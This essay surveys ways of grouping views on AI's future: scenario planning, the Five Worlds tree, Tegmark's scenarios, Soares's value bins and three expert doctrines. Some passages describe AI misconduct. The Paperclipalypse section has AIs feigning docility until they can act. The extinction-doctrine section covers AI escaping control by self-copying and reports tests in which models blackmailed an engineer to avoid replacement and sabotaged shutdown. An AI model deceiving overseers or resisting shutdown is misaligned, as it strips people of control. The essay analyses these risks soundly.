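# Grouping views on AI's future into camps and scenarios: methods, evidence and limits

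## What gets grouped when people sort views on AI's future

People who study artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how capable it will become, how soon, and whether humans will stay in control of it. They have published hundreds of predictions, with different dates, definitions and degrees of confidence. Writers, governments and companies usually reduce these to three to five groups. A group may be a scenario, such as "slowdown" or "takeover", or a set of people, such as "optimists" or "doomers". Readers who see only the groups tend to mistake them for the actual disagreement, so it matters how the groups are defined and what they leave out.

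### The basic terms

A prediction is a claim about what will happen that events can later show to be right or wrong. It may include a date, a probability or both. Some public statements about AI can't be tested this way. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objects to forecasts of human extinction on the ground that a scientific claim must be possible to prove or disprove.

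A scenario is a coherent description of one way the future could go, and it need not come with a probability. Planners have never agreed on a stricter definition. In *Defining scenario*, Spaniol and Rowland (2018) observed that each new definition makes agreement harder, so they built a composite from existing statements of the form "a scenario is...". A scenario set is a few scenarios that together should cover the important possibilities. A camp is a group of people who supposedly share a view. A taxonomy is any scheme that sorts futures or views into named groups by stated criteria.

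Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do most of the cognitive tasks that people do. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every domain. Definitions of AGI and similar terms vary, and the differences can move a forecast by decades. In December 2024 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the survey's forecast was an even chance of this by 2042 and of the automation of every occupation by 2098. The two descriptions sound nearly alike, and AI Impacts could not fully explain the 56-year gap. Anyone who sorted the 1,580 respondents into "soon" and "late" camps would get a different result from each question.

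### Where scenario work came from

Scenario planning grew out of brief stories that Herman Kahn, a defence analyst at the RAND Corporation, wrote in the late 1940s about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons, according to strategy+business. In 1967 he led an exercise at the Hudson Institute that looked ahead to the year 2000, and two planners from the oil company Shell, Pierre Wack and Ted Newland, took part. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history that draws on Shell's scenario archive, says the exercise produced two worlds. One had free trade and continued growth, and Shell renamed it the "Belle Epoque". The other was a "world of internal contradictions" with protectionism and heavy government control. Wack directed scenario work at Shell through the 1970s. His team's 1972 scenarios placed an oil supply disruption in 1975, and one came in the autumn of 1973. This near hit greatly helped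 the method's reputation, but the effect inside the company was smaller. Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, admitted that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were really acting on the 1972 set. *Ghost in a Shell* argues that the company also used scenarios to persuade governments and the public that big oil had a lasting role. Harvard Business Review (2013) wrote that Shell-style scenario planning "has never really been about predicting the future".

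### Why so few groups

Hardly anyone can keep two hundred forecasts in mind, and a reader who tries will probably remember the most vivid ones. Even six scenarios can be hard to use. In a second 1985 article, Wack recalled hearing a futurist present a set of six, which he called beautifully written and then, when pressed, "impenetrable", because managers who heard it would not know what to do. His own 1972 set also had six scenarios, which he later judged far too many.

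Using scenarios for policy limits their number even further, because someone has to work out what each future would mean for a plan. Shell's planners in France found that writing four scenarios in the detail of a normal business plan would almost quadruple their workload. A ministry's workload grows in the same way when it tests a draft law against several AI futures.

The number of scenarios also changes how people read them. According to *A perceptive and persistent pioneer* (2001), a profile of Wack, he thought that managers given one optimistic and one pessimistic scenario would settle on a point between them, and that managers given three along a single scale would pick the middle one as the most likely. He wanted four scenarios at most and preferably three: two that described different worlds, and one "surprise-free" continuation of what managers already believed, meant to show how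 fragile those beliefs were. Labelling a set of AI futures slow, medium and fast encourages readers to treat the medium one as the most likely, which Wack was trying to prevent.

### End states, paths and people

An end state is the condition the world ends up in, such as one where AI has levelled off or humans no longer control their own institutions. A path is the sequence of events that leads there. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) also separates the two, describing planners who write both end-points and narratives of how the world reaches them. People differ from both because one person can consider several futures and change their mind about all of them. The much-discussed Five Worlds scheme sorts end states, the UK government's AI scenarios combine uncertain factors into whole futures, and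 the scheme of three doctrines sorts experts.

Different paths can lead to the same end state. Humans could lose control through a sudden seizure of power by an AI system, or through forty years of small delegations that nobody reverses. A government that prepares only for the seizure, for instance with emergency shutdown powers, has done little to prevent the gradual loss. Rapid automation of AI research is a single path that might lead to either abundance under human control or the loss of that control.

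How people are grouped also depends on the question asked. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent AI risks, but academics were more sceptical about explosive growth than researchers at frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most advanced models. Most of the 25 would therefore fall into one group if sorted by worry, but would split roughly by employer if sorted by how fast they expect progress to be. Twenty-five interviews are enough to reveal this divide but too few to measure how widespread it is in the field.

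Sorting people by the outcome they think most likely can discard much of what they believe. Suppose an expert gives 60% to steady progress, 25% to a slowdown and 15% to catastrophe. This method labels her a steady-progress expert and ignores the 40% she gives to the other outcomes. A colleague at 98%, 1% and 1% gets the same label, though the two would probably disagree about how much to spend on precautions.

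Counting people by label makes this loss worse. If a panel had a hundred members who all shared this expert's views, the count would show a hundred believers in steady progress and nobody who expects catastrophe, even though the panel's average probability of catastrophe would be 15%.

Many real researchers resemble her. Portfolio reports that in the AI Impacts survey, 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 26% gave at least 25%. Someone who answers 25% still sees a 75% chance that this won't happen, so sorting people by the outcome they think most likely would group them with those who aren't worried.

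Journalistic labels can err the other way. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek digest of a Bloomberg article from September 2026, defines "doomers" as people who predict a catastrophic outcome from AI. It cites, among others, an Anthropic safety researcher who put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, and then says doomers have returned to prominence. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told Scripps News that he considers everyone's death the most likely outcome. The label fits Soares, but it may not fit the researcher, who could put the chance "above 10%" and still think survival much more likely.

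### Tests of a taxonomy

A good taxonomy has explicit criteria, so that two people sorting the same prediction put it in the same group. Its groups do not overlap, and together they cover every possibility. It also helps somebody make a decision.

Overlap between groups causes errors when people assign them probabilities. The invented expert's figures can be added up to 100% only if a slowdown and a catastrophe exclude each other, but an AI system could cause a disaster after progress had slowed. If she puts 5% on both happening, her probability of at least one is 25% plus 15% minus 5%, or 35% rather than 40%. Gaps cause the opposite problem. A possibility that nobody listed also has a probability, and an author who makes the listed groups add up to 100% assigns that probability to them instead.

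A scheme can do well on criteria, overlap and coverage and still be useless. Wack's team in France crossed two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce and whether the government would liberalise its oil market. This produced four distinct scenarios that covered every combination of the two factors, but Wack wrote that they gave planners only "obvious, simplistic, and conflicting strategic solutions". A later set of four global scenarios was internally consistent and covered a wide span of futures, but Shell's top managers could not act on it either. They routinely decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on exploratory drilling, using geological theory and comparable sites to judge the risk. The scenarios presented raw uncertainty without any such basis for judgement.

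Scenario authors often break the rule against overlap deliberately. *A perceptive and persistent pioneer* quotes Wack as wanting "different worlds, not different outcomes in the same world", and he did not regard a set of scenarios as near-forecasts, one of which would come true. Stories written on that principle share material. In all four of Shell's first global scenarios, oil-producing governments raised their tax take in 1975. Three of the 1972 scenarios started from the same energy shortage and differed in the response, which was private enterprise, government direction or no solution. A real country could easily mix private enterprise with government direction, but the stories would still have made managers think about what each response involved.

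In 1972, Shell's planners wrote a scenario to show managers how much their business-as-usual expectations depended on. It required three "miracles" at once, including oil producers happy to run down their reserves at the consumer's will, so it was not a plausible forecast. Grouping scenarios strictly by probability would have given it very little weight and ignored its purpose.

The criteria for judging scenarios reflect this practice. Chermack and colleagues summarise a study of climate scenarios at 24 Australian companies that looked at plausibility, coherence, transparency, internal consistency, creativity and relevance, plus comparability for investors. These criteria do not require scenarios to be separate from one another. Wack asked whether a set of scenarios left out something that managers would later see was important, and whether it led to action. The drawback is that readers cannot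 treat overlapping scenarios as rival forecasts or count how many experts belong to each one.

### Methods for exploring AI futures

In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, Avin (2024) compares nine tools that people use to produce pictures of AI's future. He worries about what the biologist Drew Endy called "the half pipe of doom", in which extreme utopias and dystopias take all the attention and the futures between them go unexplored. Avin concedes that no tool reliably predicts AI's future. The tools can still widen the range of futures that people consider and give them a common language for discussing which ones to aim for or avoid.

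| Tool | What it offers | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction | Free imagination, fairly open participation | Little realism or accountability, pull to extremes |
| Single-discipline studies | Depth of fact and argument | Poor predictions; expert disagreement can paralyse readers |
| Surveys | A snapshot of current beliefs; pooling offsets some biases | Poor predictions, frequent misunderstanding of questions |
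| Interdisciplinary studies | A view of the whole, contact with policymakers | Groupthink; hard to set the right scope |
| Evidence synthesis | Wide evidence base, prepared with policy in mind | Slow work on partial, fast-changing evidence |
| Trend extrapolation | Measurements that few people contest | Feedback and sudden jumps break trends |
| Participatory workshops | Expert-informed scenarios with public legitimacy | Heavy demands on money and participants' time |
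| Interactive fiction and games | Players can try out alternatives | The faults of fiction, plus limits of budget and skill |
| Role-play | Stakeholders explore a future together | Depends on the facilitator and on what players know |

Most of the chapter's references date from 2018 or earlier, so its remarks on how much work exists with each tool are out of date. For example, Avin found only a few key surveys and no participatory workshops on long-term AI. His doubts about surveys are less dated. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists two problems with surveys. Selection effects may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field, and answers differ widely depending on how a question is worded.

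Avin's most useful observation for anyone sorting people into camps is that surveys record what respondents think but not why. Respondents could all be wrong in the same way, so he treats their answers as evidence of what they currently believe. Even for that purpose, the answers need careful interpretation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* cites a 2025 survey that asked experts how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a famous set of hard mathematical questions, by 2040. A quarter gave a likelihood of 81%, and another quarter gave only 30%. This gap doesn't establish that there are two camps, because answers spread evenly along the scale would also produce one like it.

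More structured methods reveal assumptions that a single answer hides. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer in rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 risks. Assuming business as usual, they put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 (for example, more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses) above 10% for 18 of the risks. Assuming pragmatic mitigations, they put it above 10% for five. How alarmed the panel looks therefore depends heavily on the policy its members assume, and camp labels rarely include that assumption.

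Different kinds of evidence show different things about these groupings. Published arguments show which positions exist and the reasoning behind them, but not how many people hold them. Combining uncertain factors shows which futures are internally consistent. Survey answers and cluster analysis, a family of statistical methods that sort cases by similarity, can help show whether experts really fall into separate camps. Probabilities elicited from forecasters show how likely they think each scenario is. Debates between opponents can find the crux, the question whose answer would change somebody's view of the larger dispute. Experiments can test whether reading a scenario makes people too sure of it. Events since 2023 provide a check on what the scenario sets anticipated and missed. Planning studies examine which policies would do acceptably well across several futures.

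## Grouping futures by how they end

A simple way to group predictions about AI is by outcome. *Five Worlds of AI*, an April 2023 blog post by the theoretical computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak, uses a short decision tree to do this. The first question is whether AI "fizzles", meaning that progress runs out fairly soon. If it doesn't, the next question is whether civilization continues in a recognizable form. In either case, the last question is whether the result is good or bad. The tree ends in five worlds, and Aaronson and Barak didn't assign probabilities to them.

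### The five worlds

In AI-Fizzle, AI takes over some jobs and raises productivity, but falls short of what people expected in 2023. The authors compare it to nuclear power, which excited people at first but whose potential is still mostly unrealized decades later. One possible cause is that making AI more reliable raises data and computing costs so steeply that humans stay cheaper for most jobs. Another is that politics stops AI, as many would argue happened to nuclear power.

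In Futurama, a scenario named after the cartoon series, AI changes the world about as much as the scientific, industrial or information revolution did. AI systems do many expert tasks at a small fraction of the cost, but they remain tools, and hardly anyone thinks they are sentient. They reduce poverty and widen access to food, healthcare and education. When they cause harm, the reason is nearly always human negligence or malice.

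AI-Dystopia starts from similar technical assumptions. In this scenario, governments and companies use AI to watch people far more closely, and a tiny elite gets rich while many others lose their jobs. Rulers also stop depending on human subordinates, who can refuse orders.

In Singularia, AI no longer needs human data, energy or hardware to keep improving, and it pursues its own goals in the physical world. The authors liken it to an alien civilization, or to a new species that is to us what we are to *Homo erectus*. The AIs happen to treat people well and provide unlimited abundance. In Paperclipalypse, equally powerful AIs are hostile or indifferent to people, and humanity dies out. The name comes from a thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

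### What regulation each world calls for

Aaronson and Barak think regulation matters little in AI-Fizzle. In Futurama, its purpose is to keep AI's uses mostly good and prevent a slide into AI-Dystopia, so the post gives no separate rules for AI-Dystopia. They favour antitrust and open-science rules to stop a few companies or governments from controlling the technology. They would also treat AI somewhat like medicines, with trials before wide use, and might delay some releases. They would counter criminals and hostile states mainly with better defences, such as AI that detects misinformation.

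Singularia would need no regulation, except perhaps to bring it about sooner. In Paperclipalypse, the authors imagine that almost anyone with a few billion dollars could build a world-destroying AI without rare materials. Perhaps only a worldwide ban enforced by armies could then prevent disaster, and ordinary rules would delay it by a few years at most. They therefore suggest that people might concentrate on the other worlds, however likely this one is.

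Two readers objected to that suggestion. Bruno, commenting under Aaronson and Barak's post, compared a delay of a few years to the extra years a terminally ill patient might gain, which nobody would dismiss. The tree doesn't distinguish between extinction in 2030 and extinction in 2036, because both are Paperclipalypse. Another commenter, Jisk, argued that the rules proposed for Futurama would be catastrophic if AI were heading for either of the extreme worlds. Antitrust and open science would keep several developers close together, and each would have a reason to skip safety checks to get ahead.

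Aaronson agreed that different beliefs about AI can justify opposite rules, such as more openness to prevent AI-Dystopia or less to prevent Paperclipalypse. He gave experts' disagreement about which worlds are plausible as a central reason to regulate slowly and cautiously. His answer also weakens the case for focusing on the milder worlds, since a policy that suits them could make the worst one more likely.

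### The model from complexity theory

The post imitates a 1995 essay by the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo, who described five worlds called Algorithmica, Heuristica, Pessiland, Minicrypt and Cryptomania. Each world corresponds to a possible set of answers to the P versus NP problem and the main open problems of cryptography. P versus NP asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. In Algorithmica they effectively can, which would make most modern encryption breakable. In Cryptomania some problems are hard in a way that lets two strangers exchange secrets over a public channel.

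Impagliazzo's worlds rest on precise, mutually exclusive mathematical conjectures. We already live in one of them but don't know which, and a proof could rule out some of the others. Aaronson and Barak say their own five worlds are not like this. AI's effect on society depends on human discoveries, laws and politics as well as on mathematics and computing power. The result could be a mixture of the five or something outside them, and humanity could move from one to another over time.

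Their description of Paperclipalypse includes such a move. If the AIs can't yet carry out their plan, they pretend to be the docile tools of Futurama until they can. People living through that period couldn't tell from appearances whether they were in Futurama or Paperclipalypse.

No proof can settle which AI world came about, so somebody has to judge. Moderators of the prediction site Manifold will resolve its market *Which Scott Aaronson AI world will come to pass?* according to their opinions in 2150. Barak suggested using changes in economic output to distinguish among AI-Fizzle, the two middle worlds and the two extreme worlds. That could help show how large the change was, but it would do little to separate Futurama from AI-Dystopia, since an economy can grow equally fast in both.

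Even the size of the change is hard to define. In 2023, AI-Fizzle meant an effect roughly like that of nuclear power, well short of the computer revolution. In a February 2024 talk, *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, Aaronson again described a future in which progress fizzles, but he now thought language models might still change the economy and daily life as much as the internet did. That is close to the "information revolution" that had defined Futurama ten months earlier. The same forecast could therefore fall into different worlds depending on which text is used to sort it.

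### Value judgments inside the labels

Aaronson and Barak concede that people could disagree about whether the same future is Futurama or AI-Dystopia. They compare this to arguments about the present, in which one side points to the billions of people who have escaped poverty and the other to the inequality and suffering that remain.

Suppose that by 2045 AI has doubled average incomes, half of today's jobs are gone, and the police can trace anyone's movements within minutes. Two people who both think this future is 70% likely could still label it differently, with one reporting a 70% chance of Futurama and the other a 70% chance of AI-Dystopia. A reader who saw only the two reports would conclude that they disagreed about what AI will do, when they actually disagree about what is good.

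Political views have a similar effect. One commenter divided AI-Dystopia into an anarchic version, where fake news destroys trust in institutions, and an authoritarian version, where governments use AI to censor and score their citizens. He thought the left most feared the anarchic version and the right most feared the authoritarian one. Aaronson replied that such scenarios usually imply that society is already a dystopia because the wrong people hold too much power, and that AI matters mostly because it would give them more. Asked where the present belongs, Aaronson said it was closest to AI-Fizzle by definition, but that for anyone who cared most about the speed of progress, it was closest to Futurama or AI-Dystopia, "depending on your politics".

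How people classify the more extreme worlds also depends on their values. Isaac Grosof, another commenter, cared whether the future contained beings with interesting and joyful lives, and did not much mind whether they were human. By that standard, a world of flourishing AIs and no people would count as Singularia, though Aaronson and Barak's definition makes it Paperclipalypse. In *My Optimistic Vision for 2050*, Aaronson later described a future in which AI has taken over tasks that some people are needed for today. He admitted that something would be lost but said he would accept it "in a heartbeat" given the realistic alternatives. Someone who thinks being needed is a large part of a good life might call the same future a dystopia.

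### Similar histories with different endings

Daniel Paleka raised a more basic objection in the comments on Aaronson and Barak's post. He argued that they group countless detailed futures by outcome, then describe each group by the member they consider most typical. Two almost identical histories, differing in one decision by one person, could end in different groups, but the groups seem clearly separated because the members chosen to represent them are far apart.

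For example, imagine two histories that are identical until 2031, when a manager at an AI company decides whether to test a model for another month. In one, the test reveals a hidden fault, the company fixes it, and the world ends up in Singularia. In the other, the company skips the test and the world ends up in Paperclipalypse. The tree puts these histories as far apart as possible, though a regulator in 2030 would have seen no difference between them. She would need to know about the test, and neither label includes that information.

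Sorting by outcome also groups futures that have different causes. An AI industry that fails because computing is too expensive and one that a parliament bans are both AI-Fizzle, but cheaper chips would revive only the first. Paperclipalypse covers several causes too. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on extinction risk from AI, pointed out under the post that an AI doesn't need a single odd goal like making paperclips to be dangerous. An AI with thousands of desires could be just as deadly if satisfying them left no room for people.

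Paleka concluded that the classification provides no actionable information, because nobody can base a decision on an ending that hasn't happened yet. This is right about whether the result is good or bad, but less convincing about whether civilization recognizably continues. The second question depends largely on technical matters that researchers can study beforehand, such as whether AI can improve itself without human resources and whether it acts on its own goals. The argument between Jisk and Aaronson over openness shows that the answers would change policy.

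The authors' best defence is their modest aim, stated in the post, of making assumptions explicit to help ground the debate about AI risk. A commenter called matt used the tree this way almost at once. He wrote that one group of people worried about AI argues about Futurama versus AI-Dystopia and another argues about Singularia versus Paperclipalypse, so it was no wonder that they agreed on nothing. Each group assumes an answer to whether civilization continues, and the tree makes that assumption easy to notice. His remark is one reader's impression and doesn't establish how many people belong to either group.

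Aaronson later suggested, in reply to a commenter called bystander, that the worlds are points on a continuum and that a sufficiently extreme Futurama is in effect Singularia. Bystander agreed only in part, saying that a severe AI-Dystopia and Paperclipalypse might feel much the same to people without power, but that preventing them would take completely different measures.

### Futures outside the tree

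The physicist John Preskill asked where a world in which we all become cyborgs fit in Aaronson's list. Aaronson answered that it probably belonged in Singularia, AI-Dystopia or Futurama, depending on whether one thinks life as a cyborg would be heaven, hell or neither. He accepted that the omission of cyborgs and merged minds was a fair criticism of the list.

Malcolm S objected that the five worlds left out a future in which civilization changes dramatically, but with such a mixture of good and bad that people would disagree about the overall result. Aaronson replied that the post had allowed for disagreement about whether a future was good. Malcolm answered that it did so only for the two moderate worlds, Futurama and AI-Dystopia, and he plotted all five by how much changes and how good or bad the change is. AI-Fizzle sits at no change and neutral value. Futurama is a moderate change for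 the better and AI-Dystopia a moderate change for the worse, while Singularia and Paperclipalypse are large changes with very good and very bad results. No world combines large change with neutral value, though Malcolm was coming to think such a future far more likely than either extreme. In the 2024 talk, Aaronson described something close to this missing case, in which AI surpasses humans as far as humans surpass chimpanzees but never mistreats them. It changes life about as much as the last 20,000 years did, in ways that could be very good, very bad or both.

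Other commenters proposed futures that mix the worlds:

- AIs care enough about people to keep them alive but not enough to give them good lives, for instance by drugging them in tiny cages.
- AI agents own and run companies that chase income ruthlessly, using up resources and dividing society, with nobody to send to prison.
- People fight a long conflict with millions of AI agents, none of which is powerful enough to win alone.

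The authors said they would describe extreme cases and not try to be exhaustive, so these gaps don't contradict their claims. The gaps matter when a reader treats the list as complete. The commenter lewikee worried that people new to the subject would see five worlds without probabilities and assume each had a 20% chance.

### Tegmark's twelve aftermaths

The physicist Max Tegmark gave a longer list, of twelve scenarios, in his 2017 book *Life 3.0*, in a chapter about the next 10,000 years. Conn (2017) summarized them in *AI Aftermath Scenarios*, on the website of Tegmark's own institute. The table pairs each scenario with its closest match among the Five Worlds.

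| Scenario | What happens | Nearest of the Five Worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Libertarian Utopia | Humans, cyborgs, uploaded minds and superintelligences live in peace under property rights | Singularia |
| Benevolent Dictator | An AI runs society by strict rules, which most people welcome | Singularia, for those who don't mind being ruled |
| Egalitarian Utopia | Humans, cyborgs and uploaded minds live in peace with no property and a guaranteed income | Futurama, if this still counts as recognizable |
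| Gatekeeper | A superintelligence prevents any other and otherwise interferes little; technology stalls | None |
| Protector God | A hidden AI makes people happy while they still feel in control | Singularia, though it may look like Futurama |
| Enslaved God | Humans confine a superintelligence and use it for good or ill | Depends on who controls it |
| Conquerors | AI gets rid of humans | Paperclipalypse |
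| Descendants | AIs replace humans, who see them as worthy heirs | Paperclipalypse or Singularia |
| Zookeeper | AI keeps some humans, who are miserable | None |
| 1984 | A human surveillance state bans some AI research | AI-Fizzle and AI-Dystopia together |
| Reversion | Society returns to a life without modern technology | AI-Fizzle, by political choice |
| Self-destruction | Humanity dies out by other means before building superintelligence | None |

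Tegmark had a different purpose from Aaronson and Barak. In *Superintelligence survey*, Tegmark (2017) argued that we should decide what future we want and try to create it, rather than passively ask what will happen. When that page was written, 14,866 people had taken a survey accompanying the book, which asked, among other things, which of the twelve futures they preferred. The details of each future matter more to that question than its probability. Many people would judge an AI that rules openly very differently from one that hides its influence, even if both kept everyone equally happy.

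Twelve scenarios are hard to remember, and summaries of the book shorten the list again. SuperSummary, a study-guide site, sorts them into peaceful coexistence, human extinction and the prevention of superintelligence. Innovation Vista uses the same three groups and places Zookeeper with Libertarian Utopia and Protector God, as futures where a friendly AI chooses to coexist with humans. In Conn's version of Zookeeper, people feel like zoo animals and lament their fate. They survive alongside a superintelligence, so the scenario fits the category, but someone who read only the three headings would not learn that "peaceful coexistence" can include captivity. Innovation Vista also puts Egalitarian Utopia under prevention, on the grounds that nobody there has an incentive to build superintelligence. A reader going by the scenario's name would probably put it with the other utopias.

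### Soares's seven bins

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute took the opposite approach in an October 2022 essay that Rob Bensinger helped write. He ranked outcomes by value and ignored how people would live or who would be in charge. His scale covers all of the universe that we could in principle reach.

1. In a Strong Utopia, at least 95% of the future's potential value is realized.
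2. A Weak Utopia loses more than that but is at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious, merely human civilizations.
3. A Pretty Good outcome is at least as good as filling it with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022.
4. Conscious Meh is worse than that but no worse than an empty universe, and contains a lot of conscious experience.
5. Unconscious Meh covers the same range of value with little or no conscious experience.
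6. A Weak Dystopia is worse than an empty universe.
7. A Strong Dystopia is about as bad as physics allows.

The essay's example of Unconscious Meh is a universe full of molecular paperclips, so Aaronson and Barak's worst world ranks fifth of seven on this scale. The two bins below it are for futures such as endless mass suffering, which their tree has no branch for. Futurama also rates poorly on the scale. A comfortable human civilization that never left Earth would fall far short of Pretty Good, because nearly all of the reachable universe would go unused.

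Fine distinctions at the top of the scale separate futures that Singularia groups together. Two AI-run paradises could both look like utopias to the people inside, even if one achieved 96% of what was possible and the other a small fraction. The policy agenda in Forethought's *Better Futures* also covers more than survival. It includes preventing autocracy after AGI, AI rights and the governance of space as separate ways to improve the future.

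A government can't decide what to do from the value of futures alone. Soares also considered four origins: humans with superintelligence aimed at what they would ideally want, humans who never develop it, aliens with their own superintelligence, and an AI with the wrong goals. For each origin, he estimated the probability of every value bin. This separates the cause of a future from its quality, which the Five Worlds tree does not do, and lets one cause lead to several endings. His estimate for humans without superintelligence combined a 50% chance that aliens would overrun us, a 30% chance that an AI built by aliens but outside their control would do so, and a 20% chance that we would keep control. He called his numbers rough and unstable.

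The bins don't overlap and they leave nothing out, so they pass two of the usual tests of a taxonomy. They do worse on a third, explicit criteria, because sorting a future requires a theory of what is valuable. One reader began filling in his own probabilities but gave up because he was unsure whose values to use. The reply was that he should use his own idea of what is good. Two people who do this can agree about everything that will happen and still choose different bins, as they could with Futurama and AI-Dystopia.

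## Grouping experts by doctrine

Some writers group people by what they expect AI to do, rather than by whether they would welcome it. For *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2026) read papers, essays, interviews and social media posts by well-known experts. They divided the views they found into three doctrines, which they call dominance, extinction and replacement. The paper appeared as a preprint in September 2025 and in the proceedings of a conference on safe and ethical AI in July 2026. Each doctrine depends on a chain of premises, and rejecting any one of them blocks the argument.

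### The dominance doctrine

The dominance doctrine predicts that the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that it could dominate all its rivals. As Amadori and colleagues describe it, the argument has roughly six steps:

1. Superintelligence is possible and may arrive within a few years.
2. AI systems will do most of the work of AI research, so the abilities of human researchers will no longer limit progress.
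3. Whoever reaches this stage first will pull further and further ahead.
4. The leader's AI will design weapons and defences that nobody else can match.
5. The people who run the AI will be able to control it.
6. The leader can therefore disarm its rivals at little cost and stop their AI programmes.

The lead can be small at the start. Suppose two countries make the same progress, one three months behind the other. If AI's abilities double every year, the leader's AI is always about 19% more capable. If they double every month, it is always eight times as capable. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who wrote the essay series *Situational Awareness*, similarly argues that a few months could separate roughly human-level AI from far superhuman AI. A critic might reply that shortages of chips and energy would still slow the leader. Holders of the doctrine answer that AI could also speed up the design and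 production of chips.

Nuclear weapons are an objection to the last step, since a country under attack can destroy its attacker in return. Aschenbrenner expects better sensors, and robot factories that could build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. Amadori and colleagues add cyberattacks that disable the other side's ability to retaliate. The winner might not need to attack, though. Aschenbrenner would prefer that the United States offer China a deal once it is clearly winning. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share AI's peaceful benefits, in exchange for limits on the technology's spread. Whoever controlled the AI, perhaps through a backdoor hidden by an engineer, could also overthrow the winner's own government.

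### The extinction doctrine

The extinction doctrine begins with the same forecast of rapid progress and rejects the premise about control:

1. Superintelligence is possible and may arrive soon.
2. Developers won't know by then how to make it pursue the goals they choose, which researchers call the alignment problem.
3. A superintelligence with other goals would outplan anyone who tried to restrain it, and nobody could change its goals afterwards.
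4. Almost any goal requires energy, materials and computing power, so the AI would eventually take resources that people need to live.
5. Humanity therefore dies out, or at least loses power permanently.

None of these steps requires the AI to hate anyone. It might cover the planet with data centres because they help with some unrelated task. Humans could lose control suddenly, if an AI copied itself onto other hardware, or gradually, as governments and companies handed decisions to AI for fear of falling behind competitors. An AI might also make itself indispensable so that people leave it running.

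In a 2025 preprint, Amadori and colleagues cite early test results that bear on the third step. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 often tried to blackmail an engineer who was about to replace it, and OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a mechanism for shutting it down. They acknowledge that such systems were not yet capable enough to succeed. The tests suggest that an AI may resist shutdown, but they don't show whether developers will learn to prevent this in time.

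People who fear extinction often have other fears too. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) say the default trajectory has a high likelihood of catastrophe. As well as failure to control AI, they list misuse by rogue actors, war between great powers and authoritarian lock-in, an outcome close to what the dominance doctrine predicts.

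According to Amadori and colleagues, supporters of both doctrines accept that nobody could restrain a superintelligence with the wrong goals, and they differ mainly on whether developers will solve alignment first. Which doctrine someone falls under therefore depends mainly on how likely they think developers are to succeed. Two people who put that chance at 55% and 45% could end up in different doctrines while agreeing about almost everything else.

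### The replacement doctrine

The replacement doctrine predicts that AI will take over many of the tasks people do now, perhaps nearly all of them, while states and markets continue in a recognizable form. Its usual argument is as follows:

1. Larger versions of today's systems won't reach AGI, which needs scientific breakthroughs that nobody can schedule.
2. AI will therefore improve in a fairly predictable way, mostly by doing existing work faster and more cheaply.
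3. Earlier waves of automation destroyed some jobs and created others, but economies adapted.
4. No country or AI system will become strong enough to overpower all the rest.

The AI researcher François Chollet makes a strong case for the first step. He accepts that larger models keep getting more useful and could automate many jobs, but denies that this amounts to intelligence. Good sales figures for AI companies therefore wouldn't refute him. The well-known 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology" presents a similar outlook.

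People who hold the doctrine disagree about most other things, including jobs. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, expects AI to transform jobs and create new ones. The investor Marc Andreessen expects new industries to multiply rapidly even if machines take over all existing work, though he has speculated that venture capital might be the last human occupation. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that the price of labour "will fall toward zero" and proposed taxing capital and giving citizens a share of it.

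Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine add a political worry they call the intelligence curse. Rulers of some oil states can get rich without a productive population, so they have less reason to provide schools or freedoms. AI that does people's jobs could put the rulers of every country in the same position. Other concerns in this group include fake evidence in court, addictive AI companions and harmful decisions that nobody can be held responsible for.

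These people all think AI will not wipe out humanity or let one actor seize control of every state. They also think people will keep a place in the economy, if only as owners and consumers.

### The combinations without a name

The doctrines differ on whether superintelligence will arrive soon, whether people will control it, and whether it will give its holder a decisive strategic advantage. If nobody controls it, the holder is the AI itself. Yes-or-no answers to these three questions give eight combinations, though Amadori and colleagues don't draw a grid. Where superintelligence doesn't arrive soon, the last two questions in the table apply to the most advanced AI that exists.

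| Superintelligence soon? | Do people control the AI? | Decisive advantage? | Doctrine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Dominance |
| Yes | Yes | No | None: several states or companies have superintelligence and none can defeat the others |
| Yes | No | Yes | Extinction |
| Yes | No | No | None: many AI systems escape control, but no single one can take over |
| No | Yes | Yes | None: weaker AI lets one state disarm the others |
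| No | Yes | No | Replacement |
| No | No | Yes | None: an AI short of superintelligence seizes power |
| No | No | No | None: AI that nobody controls does repeated damage but can't take over |

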